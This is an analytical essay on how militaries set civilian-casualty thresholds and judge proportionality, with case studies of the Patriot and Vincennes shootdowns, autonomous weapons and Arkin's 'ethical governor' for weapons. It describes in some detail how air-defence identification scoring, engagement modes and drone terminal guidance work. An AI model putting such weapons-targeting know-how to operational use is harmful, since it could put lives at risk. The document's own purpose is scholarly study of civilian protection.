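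Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* cites the group's count of 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people. The count does not show how many deaths officers had expected. Those expectations may have been unreliable, since Nukta's *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* repeats the newspaper's finding that the military used a "crude statistical model" to assess the risk to civilians.

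The Israeli and American numbers are hard to compare directly. A limit of 20 that a mid-ranking officer can apply to strikes on almost any fighter permits far more civilian deaths overall than a limit of 30 reserved for bin Laden.

The United States no longer uses cut-off values in its estimation method. A Pentagon spokesman told Defense Daily that it stopped in 2018 because it did not find them "effective or useful". But rules of engagement are usually secret, so a particular operation could have a numerical limit without outsiders knowing.

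Experts disagree about whether dropping the values was wise. Chris Woods, then director of Airwars, argued that lower values led to less civilian harm and made commanders think about people they could not see. David Deptula, a retired general, argued that a limit of zero went far beyond what the law requires and prolonged the war, which gave Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. Neither gave figures in the interview. Figures that would settle the disagreement are hard to get because someone would have to estimate what would have happened if commanders had carried out the strikes they decided against.

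### One threshold, different strikes

Suppose a colonel may approve any strike expected to kill no more than 10 civilians. The first target is a junior fighter at home in a crowded building, and the estimate is 9 civilian deaths. His group can replace him within a week. The second is a senior commander directing an offensive by several thousand men, and the estimate is 12. The colonel can approve the first strike alone but has to ask a minister about the second, although the first is much harder to justify as proportionate.

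Now suppose the colonel approves 100 strikes on junior fighters, each with an expected toll of 9 civilians. The total expected toll is 900, and no strike has gone to the minister. A daily limit like the one the Israeli military reportedly removed would have brought the total to someone's attention.

The real toll could well be higher than 900, because a cut-off is more likely to let through estimates that are too low. Suppose that each of 200 proposed strikes can be expected to kill 12 people, but analysts estimate 9 deaths for half of them and 15 for the other half. Their estimates are right on average. The colonel can approve only the strikes estimated at 9, and those 100 strikes would kill about 1,200 people. The strikes estimated at 15 go to the minister, who may refuse them.

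The threshold also does not reflect how sure the analysts are about the target. If they are wrong about 10 of the 100 men, 10 strikes bring no military advantage, and any expected civilian deaths in those strikes are excessive. It does not reflect alternatives to an immediate strike either. Waiting until the fighter leaves the building might cut the estimate from 9 to zero, and the duty of precautions may then require the colonel to wait, even though he has the authority to approve a strike with an estimate of 9.

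Armed forces can correct part of this by setting a different threshold for each type of target, as the United States did and Israel reportedly did. But a table that allows zero civilian deaths for one rank and 30 for another contains a judgement about what each target is worth, made before the strike by someone who didn't know what the particular man would be doing that day.

### Estimates and deaths on the ground

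The journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of nearly 150 air strikes in northern Iraq for *The Uncounted* (2017), an investigation in the New York Times Magazine. They found that about one in five of the coalition strikes had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. They worked in selected areas, so the rate may not hold for the whole campaign. Other researchers' estimates of total deaths also exceed the coalition's, though by a smaller factor. Defense One's *Protecting Civilians Still Matters in Great-Power Conflict* (2019) compares the coalition's count of 1,190 civilians killed by its air strikes with independent estimates of 7,500 to 11,800, six to ten times as many.

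These comparisons directly test only the military's counts after strikes, not its estimates beforehand. An estimate can be sound even if the later count is poor, for instance because nobody visits the site. But the limit was zero for most targets during much of the campaign, so most strikes that officers approved within their own authority should have had an estimate of zero. If close to one strike in five killed civilians, many of those estimates were wrong.

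A strike in the al-Jadidah district of Mosul on 17 March 2017 shows how wrong an estimate can be. An American aircraft dropped a delayed-fuse bomb of about 500 pounds on two snipers on the second floor of a building. More than 100 civilians died. The Pentagon concluded that the bomb had set off explosives that Islamic State had planted there, a kind of secondary explosion that the method excludes. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance for two days, and the general who approved the strike did not know that civilians were inside. The investigating officer found that the general would not have approved it if he had known.

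Larry Lewis of the research group CNA, who worked on a 2010 study of civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, told Defense Daily about another pattern, in which an analyst or operator knew civilians were in the target area but the information never reached the commander. A better formula would not have helped in those cases.

The Pentagon has not published a systematic comparison of its predictions with actual deaths. Its spokesman said in 2021 that isolating the effect of one estimation tool was generally impractical because so many other things influence the toll. Lewis disagreed and said that predicted and actual outcomes did differ. Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting analyst, said that the military could not check its estimates because it had stopped investigating on the ground in 2015. He also recalled using old census figures for Iraq in 2003. A comparison could support either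 more restraint or less. Defense Daily reported that estimates that are systematically too high rule out strikes that would have hurt nobody, while estimates that are too low put civilians in danger.

Comparing predictions with outcomes requires staff and records. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reports that the Pentagon cut civilian protection staff, scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. The assistant may help the remaining staff get through reports, but it can't interview witnesses.

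The cuts to the Pentagon's civilian protection programme went against military advice. Hegseth polled senior commanders in early 2025, and none favoured ending the programme, according to ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (2026). Central Command warned in a memo that cutting it would increase the risk of misidentifying targets. By August 2026, after strikes that killed hundreds of civilians in Iran and Yemen, the Pentagon was considering partly reviving the programme.

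### The reasonable commander

Whether an attack is proportionate under the law depends on what the attacker could expect beforehand, so a high death toll doesn't prove that a strike was disproportionate. The usual test comes from the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. In 2000, a committee advising the tribunal's prosecutor on NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia noted that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would probably weigh military advantage and civilian harm differently. It suggested using the values that a "reasonable military commander" would assign to each.

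The tribunal's judges stated the test more generally in *Prosecutor v. Galić* (2003), a case about the siege of Sarajevo. They asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

The test works best for judging whether an officer had enough information. In the Mosul case, a court could ask whether a reasonable officer would have approved the strike after two days without video, or would have looked for people sheltering in the building first. The test helps much less in deciding whether civilian deaths would be "excessive". If reasonable commanders who know the same facts would accept anything from 2 to 20 deaths, only those who accept more than 20 would fail the test.

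People who apply the test after a strike also have to ignore what they know about the result. Broude and Levy (2019), in *Outcome Bias and Expertise in Investigations under International Humanitarian Law*, tested whether they can by giving short descriptions of military decisions to laypeople, legal experts and people with field experience. Knowing the outcome, especially the harm to civilians, generally changed their verdict on the decision. Expertise reduced the effect somewhat, and people who had made operational decisions may have been less prone to it than the legal experts. This is an argument for including experienced officers in investigations, although they may be lenient towards their colleagues.

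A written estimate of civilian casualties made before a strike records what the commander was told. An investigator can then assess the decision against that estimate rather than the number of civilians killed.

### How far experts agree

*Unreliable protection* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues, 2020), the largest test of such judgement, surveyed 289 academic experts on the law or ethics of war from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public. Participants read two wartime scenarios and answered questions about how much harm to civilians would be legitimate in each.

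The researchers assessed reliability by testing whether experts' answers converged, responded to the facts that ought to matter, and resisted bias. Experts and officers adjusted their answers appropriately when relevant facts changed, but laypeople did not. The experts also understood the principle in the abstract. However, neither the academics nor the officers came reasonably close to agreeing on how many deaths were acceptable.

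Part of the disagreement followed nationality. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals* reports that the level of agreement within each group differed markedly between Americans and non-Americans, and that Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian deaths than American officers did. The officers were answering a questionnaire in peacetime. Journalists later reported much looser limits in Gaza than the Israeli answers might have suggested, so officers' stated views are a weak guide to what an army will permit after an attack on its own country.

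The study covered only two scenarios, and real commanders have legal advisers, colleagues and orders that may bring their decisions closer together. Even so, the study weakens the reasonable commander test in an important way. The Yugoslavia committee expected lawyers and soldiers to disagree with each other and hoped that the soldiers' values would provide a standard, but the officers in this study had no common standard.

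Judgements also vary with political views. Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues, in *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* (2016), asked 331 lawyers and legal academics to judge cases of targeted killing, the deliberate killing of suspected terrorists in military operations abroad. The experts' answers followed the relevant facts, but also tracked their ideological preferences. The link with ideology is only a correlation, because researchers cannot assign people their politics. The researchers found no sign that the experts processed the facts in a biased way. Experts with different politics seem to have begun with different views and then adjusted them in the same direction when the facts changed.

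The same study also tested whether a test with more explicit steps would make experts more responsive to the facts and less influenced by their preferences, as the researchers expected. Under the law of war, judging proportionality usually means weighing civilian harm against military advantage in a single step. In 2006, Israel's Supreme Court added two questions for targeted killings: whether the killing would serve its military purpose, and whether a less harmful option such as capture was available. The pattern was the same under both versions. Breaking the judgement into written steps did not remove the influence of values, because the last step is still to judge whether the gain is worth the harm.

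### Whether lives and military advantage can share a scale

A defensible exchange rate between civilian lives and military advantage could end this disagreement. Sulitzeanu-Kenan described the missing rate as a coefficient that, multiplied by the military value of an attack, would give the number of civilian deaths permitted. He had hoped that experts would supply it, but they could not. Anyone programming a proportionality test would need it too.

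Many philosophers and lawyers think that no fixed number of civilian deaths corresponds to a given military advantage, because the two are incommensurable, meaning that no common unit measures both. One argument for this uses small improvements. Suppose a commander can't decide whether destroying a bridge is worth five expected deaths. If the two were exactly equal in value, any small extra advantage, such as closing the bridge for one more day, should settle the matter in favour of attacking. Often the commander remains just as unsure, so the two were not equal, although neither clearly outweighed the other. A formula would have to rank one above the other or treat them as equal, and on this view each of those answers would be false.

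The objection that civilian harm and military advantage have no common measure concerns the less obvious cases, and some comparisons remain easy. If two weapons would destroy a bridge equally well, the commander should choose the one that would kill fewer civilians. Killing 500 civilians to destroy a single rifle is excessive on any view.

The reply is that commanders have to decide those cases anyway, and their decisions imply an exchange rate between civilian deaths and military advantage whether or not anyone writes it down. An officer who approves a strike on a rocket launcher that is expected to kill six civilians has treated destroying the launcher as worth at least six deaths. If another officer refuses a strike on an identical launcher that is expected to kill two, that officer has treated destroying it as worth less than two.

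This inconsistency can lead to more civilian deaths. Suppose the first officer has one launcher in his sector, with six expected civilian deaths, and attacks it. The second has two launchers in hers, with two expected civilian deaths each, and attacks neither. Together they destroy one launcher and kill six civilians. If both had followed a limit of three deaths per launcher, they would have destroyed two launchers and killed four civilians. The common limit gives more military advantage for less civilian harm, whatever the true value of a launcher.

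The reply is convincing for targets that are alike, and it is a good reason for armed forces to set common limits for types of target that come up often. It is less convincing when targets differ. A launcher about to fire on a city is a more valuable target than one under repair, and a bridge's military value can change within days. The example also doesn't show that three is the right limit. With a limit of one, no civilians would have been killed and no launchers destroyed, and choosing between one and three raises the original problem again.

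Some of those involved in the research have looked for other ways to control these decisions. *In Bello Proportionality* (2022), a philosophical follow-up to the experiment, argues that such wide disagreement casts serious doubt on experts' ability to give practical guidance. It proposes approaching proportionality through virtue ethics, which starts from the character of the person who decides. This may help in training officers, but outsiders would find it hard to check whether a particular strike met the standard. Amichai Cohen, a law professor at the Israel Democracy Institute, would concentrate on what the military does before it decides to attack and on how it investigates harm to civilians afterwards. Much of this can be put into explicit criteria, such as whether the imagery was recent and whether anyone went to the site to count the dead. Inspectors can agree on these points even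 if they disagree about how many civilian deaths would be justified to destroy a launcher.

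## Weapons that fire when preset conditions are met

A sea mine, a ship's close-in gun or an air-defence battery in automatic mode can attack without a person choosing the target. Its target profile consists of a few things that sensors can measure, such as speed, sound or a radio reply. The people who deploy the weapon have to weigh civilian deaths against military advantage when they decide where to put it and when to switch it on, because the profile does not include that judgement.

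### Mines and missiles that search

A pressure-activated landmine explodes when someone steps on it, which is about the simplest condition a weapon can have. A child can set it off as well as a soldier, and it keeps working after the war ends.

The US Navy's CAPTOR mine, which entered service in 1979, used a far more selective condition. It was a torpedo in a capsule anchored in deep water. According to *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper from the Washington research institute CNAS, the mine ignored surface ships and released its torpedo only when its sonar detected a hostile submarine. There were no civilian objects at those depths to hit by mistake. Friendly submarines stayed safe because their crews knew where the minefields were.

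An anti-radiation missile homes in on the signal from a radar. Few civilian objects transmit like an air-defence radar, so the signal is a good condition for an attack, but an enemy can imitate it. According to the US Army's 1987 manual for the Patriot air-defence system, *Operations and Training Patriot*, crews placed decoys 400 to 600 metres to one side of their own radar to draw such missiles away.

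Some weapons search for a target after launch. The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which the US Navy fielded in the early 1980s, flew to a ship's estimated position and, if it found nothing there, searched the area the ship could have reached during the flight. During a half-hour flight, a ship travelling at 30 knots can cover 15 nautical miles, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 700 square nautical miles. If the missile takes twice as long to arrive, the circle is four times as large and may contain four times as many tankers and fishing boats. The Navy never used the missile in combat and has since retired it.

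### How a Patriot battery identifies and engages aircraft

The 1987 manual describes in detail how a Patriot crew turned its expectations about an air battle into conditions a computer could apply, though the software has changed since then.

Before the battle, officers enter zones into the computer: areas where they expect friendly or hostile flights to originate, areas that aircraft may not enter, and corridors for safe passage. They also enter a speed that counts as a sign of a friendly aircraft, and decide whether jamming counts as a sign of a hostile one. Battalion headquarters can send the same values to every battery. Batteries using different values could give the same aircraft conflicting identities.

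Once the radar is tracking an aircraft, the system can send it a coded radio query. Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment on a friendly aircraft answers automatically. If the aircraft gives a valid reply in the encrypted mode, Mode 4, the system classifies it as a "true friend" whatever else it is doing. Otherwise, the computer adds points for friendly signs, subtracts points for hostile ones, and uses the total to assign an identity every few seconds. The crew can choose between sets of point values for peacetime, heightened alert and war, but cannot change the individual values.

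The real values are classified, so suppose that coming from a hostile area and entering a prohibited area each subtract 30 points, and flying in a safe corridor adds 40. The computer labels anything that scores −50 or below as hostile. A friendly bomber with broken IFF equipment that returns from enemy territory along the corridor scores +10, and the computer labels it unknown. If it leaves the corridor to avoid a storm and crosses a prohibited area, it scores −60 and the computer labels it hostile. An enemy pilot who finds the corridor and flies along it also scores +10.

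Commanders set a weapons control status for the whole area or for particular zones. Under "weapons hold" the system engages nothing automatically, though an operator can still fire at a hostile aircraft. Under "weapons tight" it can engage hostile aircraft, and under "weapons free" it can also engage unknown ones. It does not engage anything it has identified as friendly.

The computer then checks whether the aircraft threatens any listed site, each of which has a priority from 1 to 8. It calculates how many seconds remain before a missile would be too late to protect the site, and puts the threats in a queue that it updates every second. In semiautomatic mode, an operator must order each engagement. In automatic mode, the system fires by itself after the target has been in the queue for a review period, which the crew can set from 0 to 30 seconds.

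Just before launch, the system queries the aircraft one last time. A valid encrypted reply cancels the engagement, and a reply in certain unencrypted modes puts it on hold. If the battery's own IFF equipment is unavailable, the system skips this check.

The US Army preferred the automatic mode because it expected intense air raids. For a person on the loop, the power to stop an attack is useful only if the review period is long enough. An operator may be able to examine one doubtful aircraft in 30 seconds, but may have no time to examine any if the period is set to zero.

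### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado over Kuwait as it returned from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The battery was watching for ballistic missiles, but its computer also classified other threats, including anti-radiation missiles that might attack the battery. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the system analysed speed, range, altitude and angle of descent.

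When the Tornado began to descend towards its base, it met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, explains that the criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The inquiry board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

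The Tornado also gave no IFF reply. Ground crew had tested its encrypted IFF before the engines started, and there is evidence that the navigator checked the switches at the right times, but the board found no firm evidence that the equipment answered any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that the cockpit might not have indicated. Procedures existed for flying with failed IFF, but the crew could not follow them without knowing about the fault. The missile battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used.

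The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They had trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had to reach headquarters through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. FlightGlobal reported that they were monitoring up to 50 tracks and that the unit had hit an Iraqi missile the day before. The symbol on their screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them, and they fired. The board concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

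The crew had followed their rules of engagement, and US Central Command concluded that they had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Human approval added little judgement because the person who made the final decision had almost no evidence apart from the computer's classification and the missing reply, which was itself one of the criteria.

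A missing IFF reply is weak evidence that a track is a missile when friendly aircraft greatly outnumber enemy missiles. Suppose 1,000 friendly flights pass a battery for every real anti-radiation missile, and one flight in 200 has broken IFF equipment. For every missile, five friendly aircraft will then fail to reply. If the missile criteria are so broad that one in five of those aircraft fits them, half of the tracks that the computer labels as missiles will be friendly aircraft. Narrower criteria would reduce that share but could miss an unfamiliar missile.

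In April 2003, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Central Command found that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an incoming Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Agreement between three groups adds little confirmation if they all rely on data from the same type of radar and software. A call to the air controllers who knew where friendly jets were flying would have been a better check.

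### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian Airbus over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter, although the ship's sensors had recorded its flight correctly.

The *Vincennes* carried Aegis, a combat system that links a ship's radar, computers and weapons. Its operators can enter if-then rules, which the Navy calls doctrine. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) lists the rules in force that day. One marked an unidentified aircraft as an assumed enemy if it was at least 30 miles away, above 55,000 feet and flying at 1,150 to 2,200 knots. The Airbus never went above 13,500 feet and was flying at about 380 knots, so it met neither the altitude nor the speed condition.

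The captain, William Rogers, turned the firing key for the missiles himself; no automatic rule fired them. The ship also had two close-in guns that can shoot at incoming missiles by themselves, but one was out of order and the other was in automatic mode with "hold fire" switched on.

The radar detected the Airbus 47 nautical miles away, just after it took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport the Iranian military also used. The plane stayed inside its air corridor, climbed steadily and sent an IFF code in the mode airliners use. But an operator on the *Vincennes* also picked up a momentary reply in a military mode, carrying a code the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. He had set his IFF equipment to the area around the airport, and it did not follow the Airbus, so the reply may have come from a military aircraft on the ground.

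Rogers was fighting Iranian gunboats and relied on spoken reports about the aircraft. He had permission to fire once it came within 20 miles, but he held off, partly because the ship hadn't detected a fighter's radar. The aircraft didn't answer repeated radio warnings. In the last minute, an operator began to report that it was descending. The officer advising Rogers on air defence passed this on without checking his own readout, which would have shown that the aircraft was climbing. Rogers fired about seven minutes after the ship first detected the aircraft.

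Medical experts who advised the investigation suggested that the operator experienced "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress reject information that contradicts what they already believe. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* describes another source of confusion. The computer had changed the Airbus's track number and given the old number to a US Navy jet. When Rogers asked about the old number, he was told that the aircraft was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet. The sensors were right, but the change of track numbers helped to mislead the crew. The ship's large screens also could not show altitude.

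The captain of a nearby frigate, the USS *Sides*, judged correctly that the aircraft was an airliner. His radar showed it climbing gradually, and he knew of no signals from it that would indicate an F-14. He did not pass on his conclusion because he assumed the *Vincennes* crew had better information.

CNAS argues that better automatic processing of the data might have prevented the shootdown. That is plausible for a program that used altitude, speed, IFF and the air corridor. But another explicit criterion, in the standing orders, required ships to label every aircraft from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". The rules of engagement also warned that a suicide attacker might behave normally until the last moment, so normal behaviour was not enough to clear an aircraft. A program that fired at any assumed enemy that approached the ship and ignored warnings would have shot down the Airbus too, perhaps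 sooner, because Rogers let it pass the 20-mile point before firing.

The two senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much the false report of a descent mattered. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought it might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it probably had not decided the outcome, because the aircraft had come from a military airfield, was heading for the ship during a battle and had not answered. If Crowe was right, the criteria for treating an aircraft as a threat were as much to blame as the false report. Crist said he would correct the order that all flights from Iran be treated as assumed enemies.

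### Limits on target, area and time

A weapon's sensors cannot detect everything that determines whether an attack is lawful, such as a tank crew's wish to surrender. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) describes how people can compensate by limiting the type of target and the area and duration of the search, keeping civilians out of the area, or supervising the weapon so they can intervene. States are debating whether to include such limits in a treaty.

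Simple arithmetic shows why limits on area work. If a weapon searches an area for one type of target,

expected false matches = look-alikes per square mile × square miles searched × chance of mistaking each one

Suppose there is one truck resembling a missile launcher in every two square miles, and the weapon misidentifies 2 per cent of such trucks as launchers. In a search of 62 square miles, the expected number of false matches is 0.5 × 62 × 0.02 = 0.62. If the commander limits the search to 6.2 square miles, the expected number falls to 0.062 with the same sensor. Reducing the search time also lowers the number, because fewer new trucks drive into the area. A more distinctive target has fewer look-alikes, and the weapon is less likely to mistake them for it.

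The Pentagon developed LOCAAS, a loitering munition, to find mobile missile launchers. A loitering munition flies over an area while it looks for a target. According to CNAS, LOCAAS could fly up to 70 miles, search 62 square miles and attack anything that matched a stored library of targets. The tests succeeded, but defence officials never fielded it because they thought the risk of hitting the wrong object was too high, especially if it searched a larger area or flew for longer. A data link would have let an operator check the target, but it would have cost more and added vulnerabilities.

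The United States did use the CBU-105, a bomb that releases 40 small warheads, during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Each warhead uses laser and infrared sensors to find an armoured vehicle. One bomb can cover about 1,500 by 500 feet. The LOCAAS search area was about 2,300 times as large. The Pentagon classes the CBU-105 as semi-autonomous because a person has already selected the group of vehicles.

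Limits on where a weapon can fire work only if someone knows what else will be in the area. The Tornado flew home by the published route, at the prescribed speed and height. The British inquiry noted that it might have taken a different route if the planners had considered the Patriot batteries' locations and missile range. Keeping the aircraft out of that range would have protected it even with broken IFF equipment and the same broad criteria for identifying missiles.

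Automatic defence of a ship benefits from short range because most distant aircraft never come close enough to meet the conditions for firing. Designers still have to deal with false radar tracks that appear close to the ship and seem to be attacking it. When firing is automatic, they aim for many years between false engagements.

### Drones in Ukraine and defence against them

In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio signals between drones and their pilots, and the signal often fails near the target, where the drone flies low. Manufacturers have responded with software that can finish the attack after the signal is lost. The pilot marks a vehicle on the video, and the software keeps steering the drone towards it.

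Like the CBU-105, such a drone would count as semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. But the pilot can no longer call off the attack if a civilian walks up to the vehicle, and the software may lose the vehicle in smoke and follow a similar one. Usually only seconds remain before impact, which limits how much can change. A drone that loses its link and then searches for a new target is much closer to LOCAAS, and its safety depends far more on how large an area it can search and for how long.

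Outsiders cannot easily tell how often drones choose their own targets in combat. A video of a drone hitting a truck looks much the same whether the pilot steered the drone all the way, the software finished the attack, or the software found the truck. A software update can also change what the same drone does. Reliable figures would require access to the drones' settings and flight records, which armies have good reasons to keep secret.

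Automatic firing also suits defence against drones, because many cheap drones can arrive at once. But speed and altitude are less useful for identifying drones than for identifying missiles. The propeller-driven attack drones that Russia sends against Ukrainian cities can fly at about 100 knots, roughly the speed of a small private plane. Ukraine closed its airspace to civil flights in February 2022, which made it much less likely that a slow, unidentified aircraft was carrying civilians. Using that speed as a criterion for firing would be far more dangerous near a busy airport.

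Closing the airspace to civilians does not protect friendly military aircraft. In December 2024, a US Navy ship shot down an American Super Hornet over the Red Sea after the jet was mistaken for a Houthi missile, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly-Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI Systems*. Both people on board ejected safely. In 2003, Patriot operators had mistaken an earlier version of the same jet, the F/A-18 Hornet, for an Iraqi missile.

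## Writing the law of war as a computer program

A Patriot battery's criteria describe speeds, headings and radio replies. Some researchers have proposed programming the legal limits themselves into a weapon, so that it can fire only if a formal rule permits. The weapon would check for a nearby hospital or a surrendering soldier before each shot.

### The ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, led the first full design of such a program between 2007 and 2009. The US Army Research Office funded it with a three-year grant of $300,000, according to Communications of the ACM, which also reported that it was unclear when or if the Pentagon would use the system.

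Arkin called the central component an ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine at a safe speed. It sits between the robot's control software and its weapons. When the software proposes an attack, the governor either lets the command through or blocks it and reports which rule was the reason.

The governor applies prohibitions, which forbid an attack, and obligations, which require one. Each rule has a plain-language description, a note of the law or order it comes from, a switch that makes it active or inactive, and a logical form that the computer can evaluate. For example, the prohibition that protects cultural sites applies when "the target has been identified" and "the target is near a cultural landmark" are both true. Rules from the law of war stay in a permanent database, which two people must unlock before anyone can change it. Rules of engagement go into a temporary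 database for each mission.

Arkin told Robohub that the logic did not have to be deep because the material is "so explicit in many cases". A list of hospitals is explicit, but a word such as "near" is less so, because the law sets no distance and a programmer has to choose one.

### The decision rule

Before the governor considers any target, people must have authorised lethal force for the mission and accepted responsibility for it. The rest of the rule can be written as one line:

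fire = identified AND (no prohibition applies) AND (at least one obligation applies) AND (expected harm is acceptable)

The weapon therefore holds its fire by default. It does not attack even a lawful target unless it has been ordered to. A prohibition also overrides any number of obligations.

The last condition stands in for proportionality. People rate the importance of the target from 1 to 5, and the program classifies the expected harm to civilians as none, low, medium or high. The most harm the program accepts is none for a target rated 1, low for a 2, medium for a 3 or 4, and high for a 5. The designers described these values as purely hypothetical.

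### The rule applied to one convoy

Arkin's team tested the governor in a simulation. In one scenario, an unmanned aircraft finds an enemy convoy between a hospital, a crowded block of flats and a stationary taxi. The governor needs the following inputs. The designers supplied them all in the simulation, so the last column shows where each would come from in a real mission.

| Input | Value | Source |
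|---|---|---|
| Permission to use lethal force | Given | The people who authorise the mission |
| Location | Inside an approved "kill zone" | The convoy's position and a map that officers drew beforehand |
| Identity | Enemy convoy | Sensors and recognition software, with a level of certainty that people chose beforehand |
| Obligation | "Enemy convoys must be engaged" | The rules of engagement for the mission |
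| Importance | 2 out of 5 | People's assessment before the flight |
| Bystanders | Hospital to the west, flats to the north, taxi to the south | Maps, sensors and outside intelligence |
| Weapon effects | Chance of success and damage radii for each weapon | The designers' invented figures |

The convoy counts as identified, no prohibition rules out attacking it, and one obligation applies. The program then searches for a weapon and a release position. It starts with the most effective weapon, a 500-pound guided bomb with a 90 per cent chance of destroying the convoy. It rejects every position from which the bomb would damage the hospital or the flats, and picks the least harmful of the rest. The people in the taxi might still die. The program classes this as low harm, which a rating of 2 allows, so the aircraft drops the bomb.

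The program moves on to a weaker weapon only if the stronger one has no acceptable position, so it never evaluated the aircraft's four Hellfire missiles. By the designers' figures, a Hellfire could hurt bystanders within 20 feet and the bomb could hurt them within 2,000 feet. One Hellfire had only a 20 per cent chance of destroying the convoy, but all four would have had a 59 per cent chance (1 − 0.8⁴) if their chances were independent. The program's search order settled whether to accept 59 per cent instead of 90 to spare the taxi, although deciding whether the duty of precautions requires this is a matter of judgement.

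### What a proof can cover

Because the rule is a logical formula, engineers could use formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification for every possible input. For a rule with 20 yes-or-no inputs, a proof would cover all of the million or so combinations, whereas testers might try a few thousand.

Such a proof could establish that the weapon never fires when a prohibition applies, or that marking a soldier as surrendering always blocks the shot. It could also reveal drafting mistakes, such as a prohibition so broad that it would block every attack. The proof assumes that every firing command passes through the governor, that the hardware works, and that the active rules are the ones the engineers checked. The last assumption can fail because Arkin's design lets operators override individual rules.

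But proving that the weapon fires only at targets marked as enemies does not prove that the marking is correct. Suppose the required certainty is 95 per cent, the recognition software's certainty figures are accurate, and the weapon fires at 200 targets that only just reach that level. About ten of those targets were probably not enemies, even though the program followed its rule every time.

To prove that software identifies combatants correctly, engineers would need to specify what a combatant is in terms of pixels and other sensor readings. Nobody has such a specification, so engineers train the software on examples instead. They can measure how often it errs on test images, but the error rate may differ in another city or against fighters who have changed their clothes. Surrender poses the same difficulty because a soldier may surrender by raising both hands, waving a shirt, or climbing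 out of a tank and walking away.

### Wrong inputs, undefined terms and unforeseen cases

A governor that works perfectly can still allow an attack on the wrong target if its inputs are wrong. Its designers assumed that machines would eventually identify targets accurately, and Arkin's *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* lists telling combatants from noncombatants among the "daunting problems remaining". Devitt's *Meaningful Human Command* (2023) gives the example of a sensor that reports 95 per cent confidence that it has found an enemy truck when it is pointed at cardboard cut-outs of wheels. The figure measures how well the image fits what the software learned in training, and an enemy who knows this can design a decoy to fit it. In the Kabul strike, people would have supplied the wrong input, and a governor that relied on their assessment would have allowed the launch.

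Other errors come from terms that have no agreed test. If a programmer decides that "near" a landmark means within 200 metres, that number becomes the law for this weapon. In the convoy scenario, the program protected the hospital only from structural damage, which the bomb could cause within 500 feet. A drafter who required the hospital to be outside the 2,000-foot radius within which the bomb could hurt bystanders might have ruled out the bomb. The table for proportionality has the same weakness on a larger scale. If lives and military advantage have no common measure, the table can only record the balance its drafters chose, as a casualty threshold does. Inspecting the weapon to confirm that it followed the table would not show that the table was right.

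Cases that the rule writers did not foresee can cause errors even when every term is clear and every input is correct. The governor's default protects an unfamiliar kind of target, because no obligation will match it, but it does not help when a familiar target has an unfamiliar feature. The obligation "Enemy convoys must be engaged" matches a convoy carrying captured soldiers, or one that has stopped to rescue villagers from a flood. Unless someone has written a prohibition for that situation and the sensors can detect it, the weapon attacks, whereas a human pilot might hold fire even with no orders about floods.

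Unforeseen cases can also make the weapon too cautious. In another of the team's scenarios, the governor blocked an attack on enemy soldiers at a funeral because a cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. If a mortar crew were shelling a village from inside the cemetery, the same prohibition would block an attack on the crew, even though the law may allow one. The drafters could add an exception for enemies who are firing, but the rule would then also depend on the sensors to identify who was firing, and they could be wrong.

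### Conditions that a commander signs in advance

Arkin's design does not specify who should set the conditions or how carefully. Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, proposes a procedure for setting them, called an advance control directive. It is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients record which treatments to give or withhold if they later become unable to decide. A commander would likewise set binding conditions before deploying a machine that will act too fast for people to follow, or so slowly that they stop paying attention.

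The commander would first work through possible situations in simulation with lawyers, engineers and operational experts. They would slow down fast engagements and speed up slow ones so that people could examine each decision. The directive would then describe the machine and the conditions in which it can work, and list the missions the commander authorises. It would also record the legal obligations, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for each function. Devitt argues that any justified autonomous weapon ought to have such a directive, but does not argue that any particular weapon is justified.

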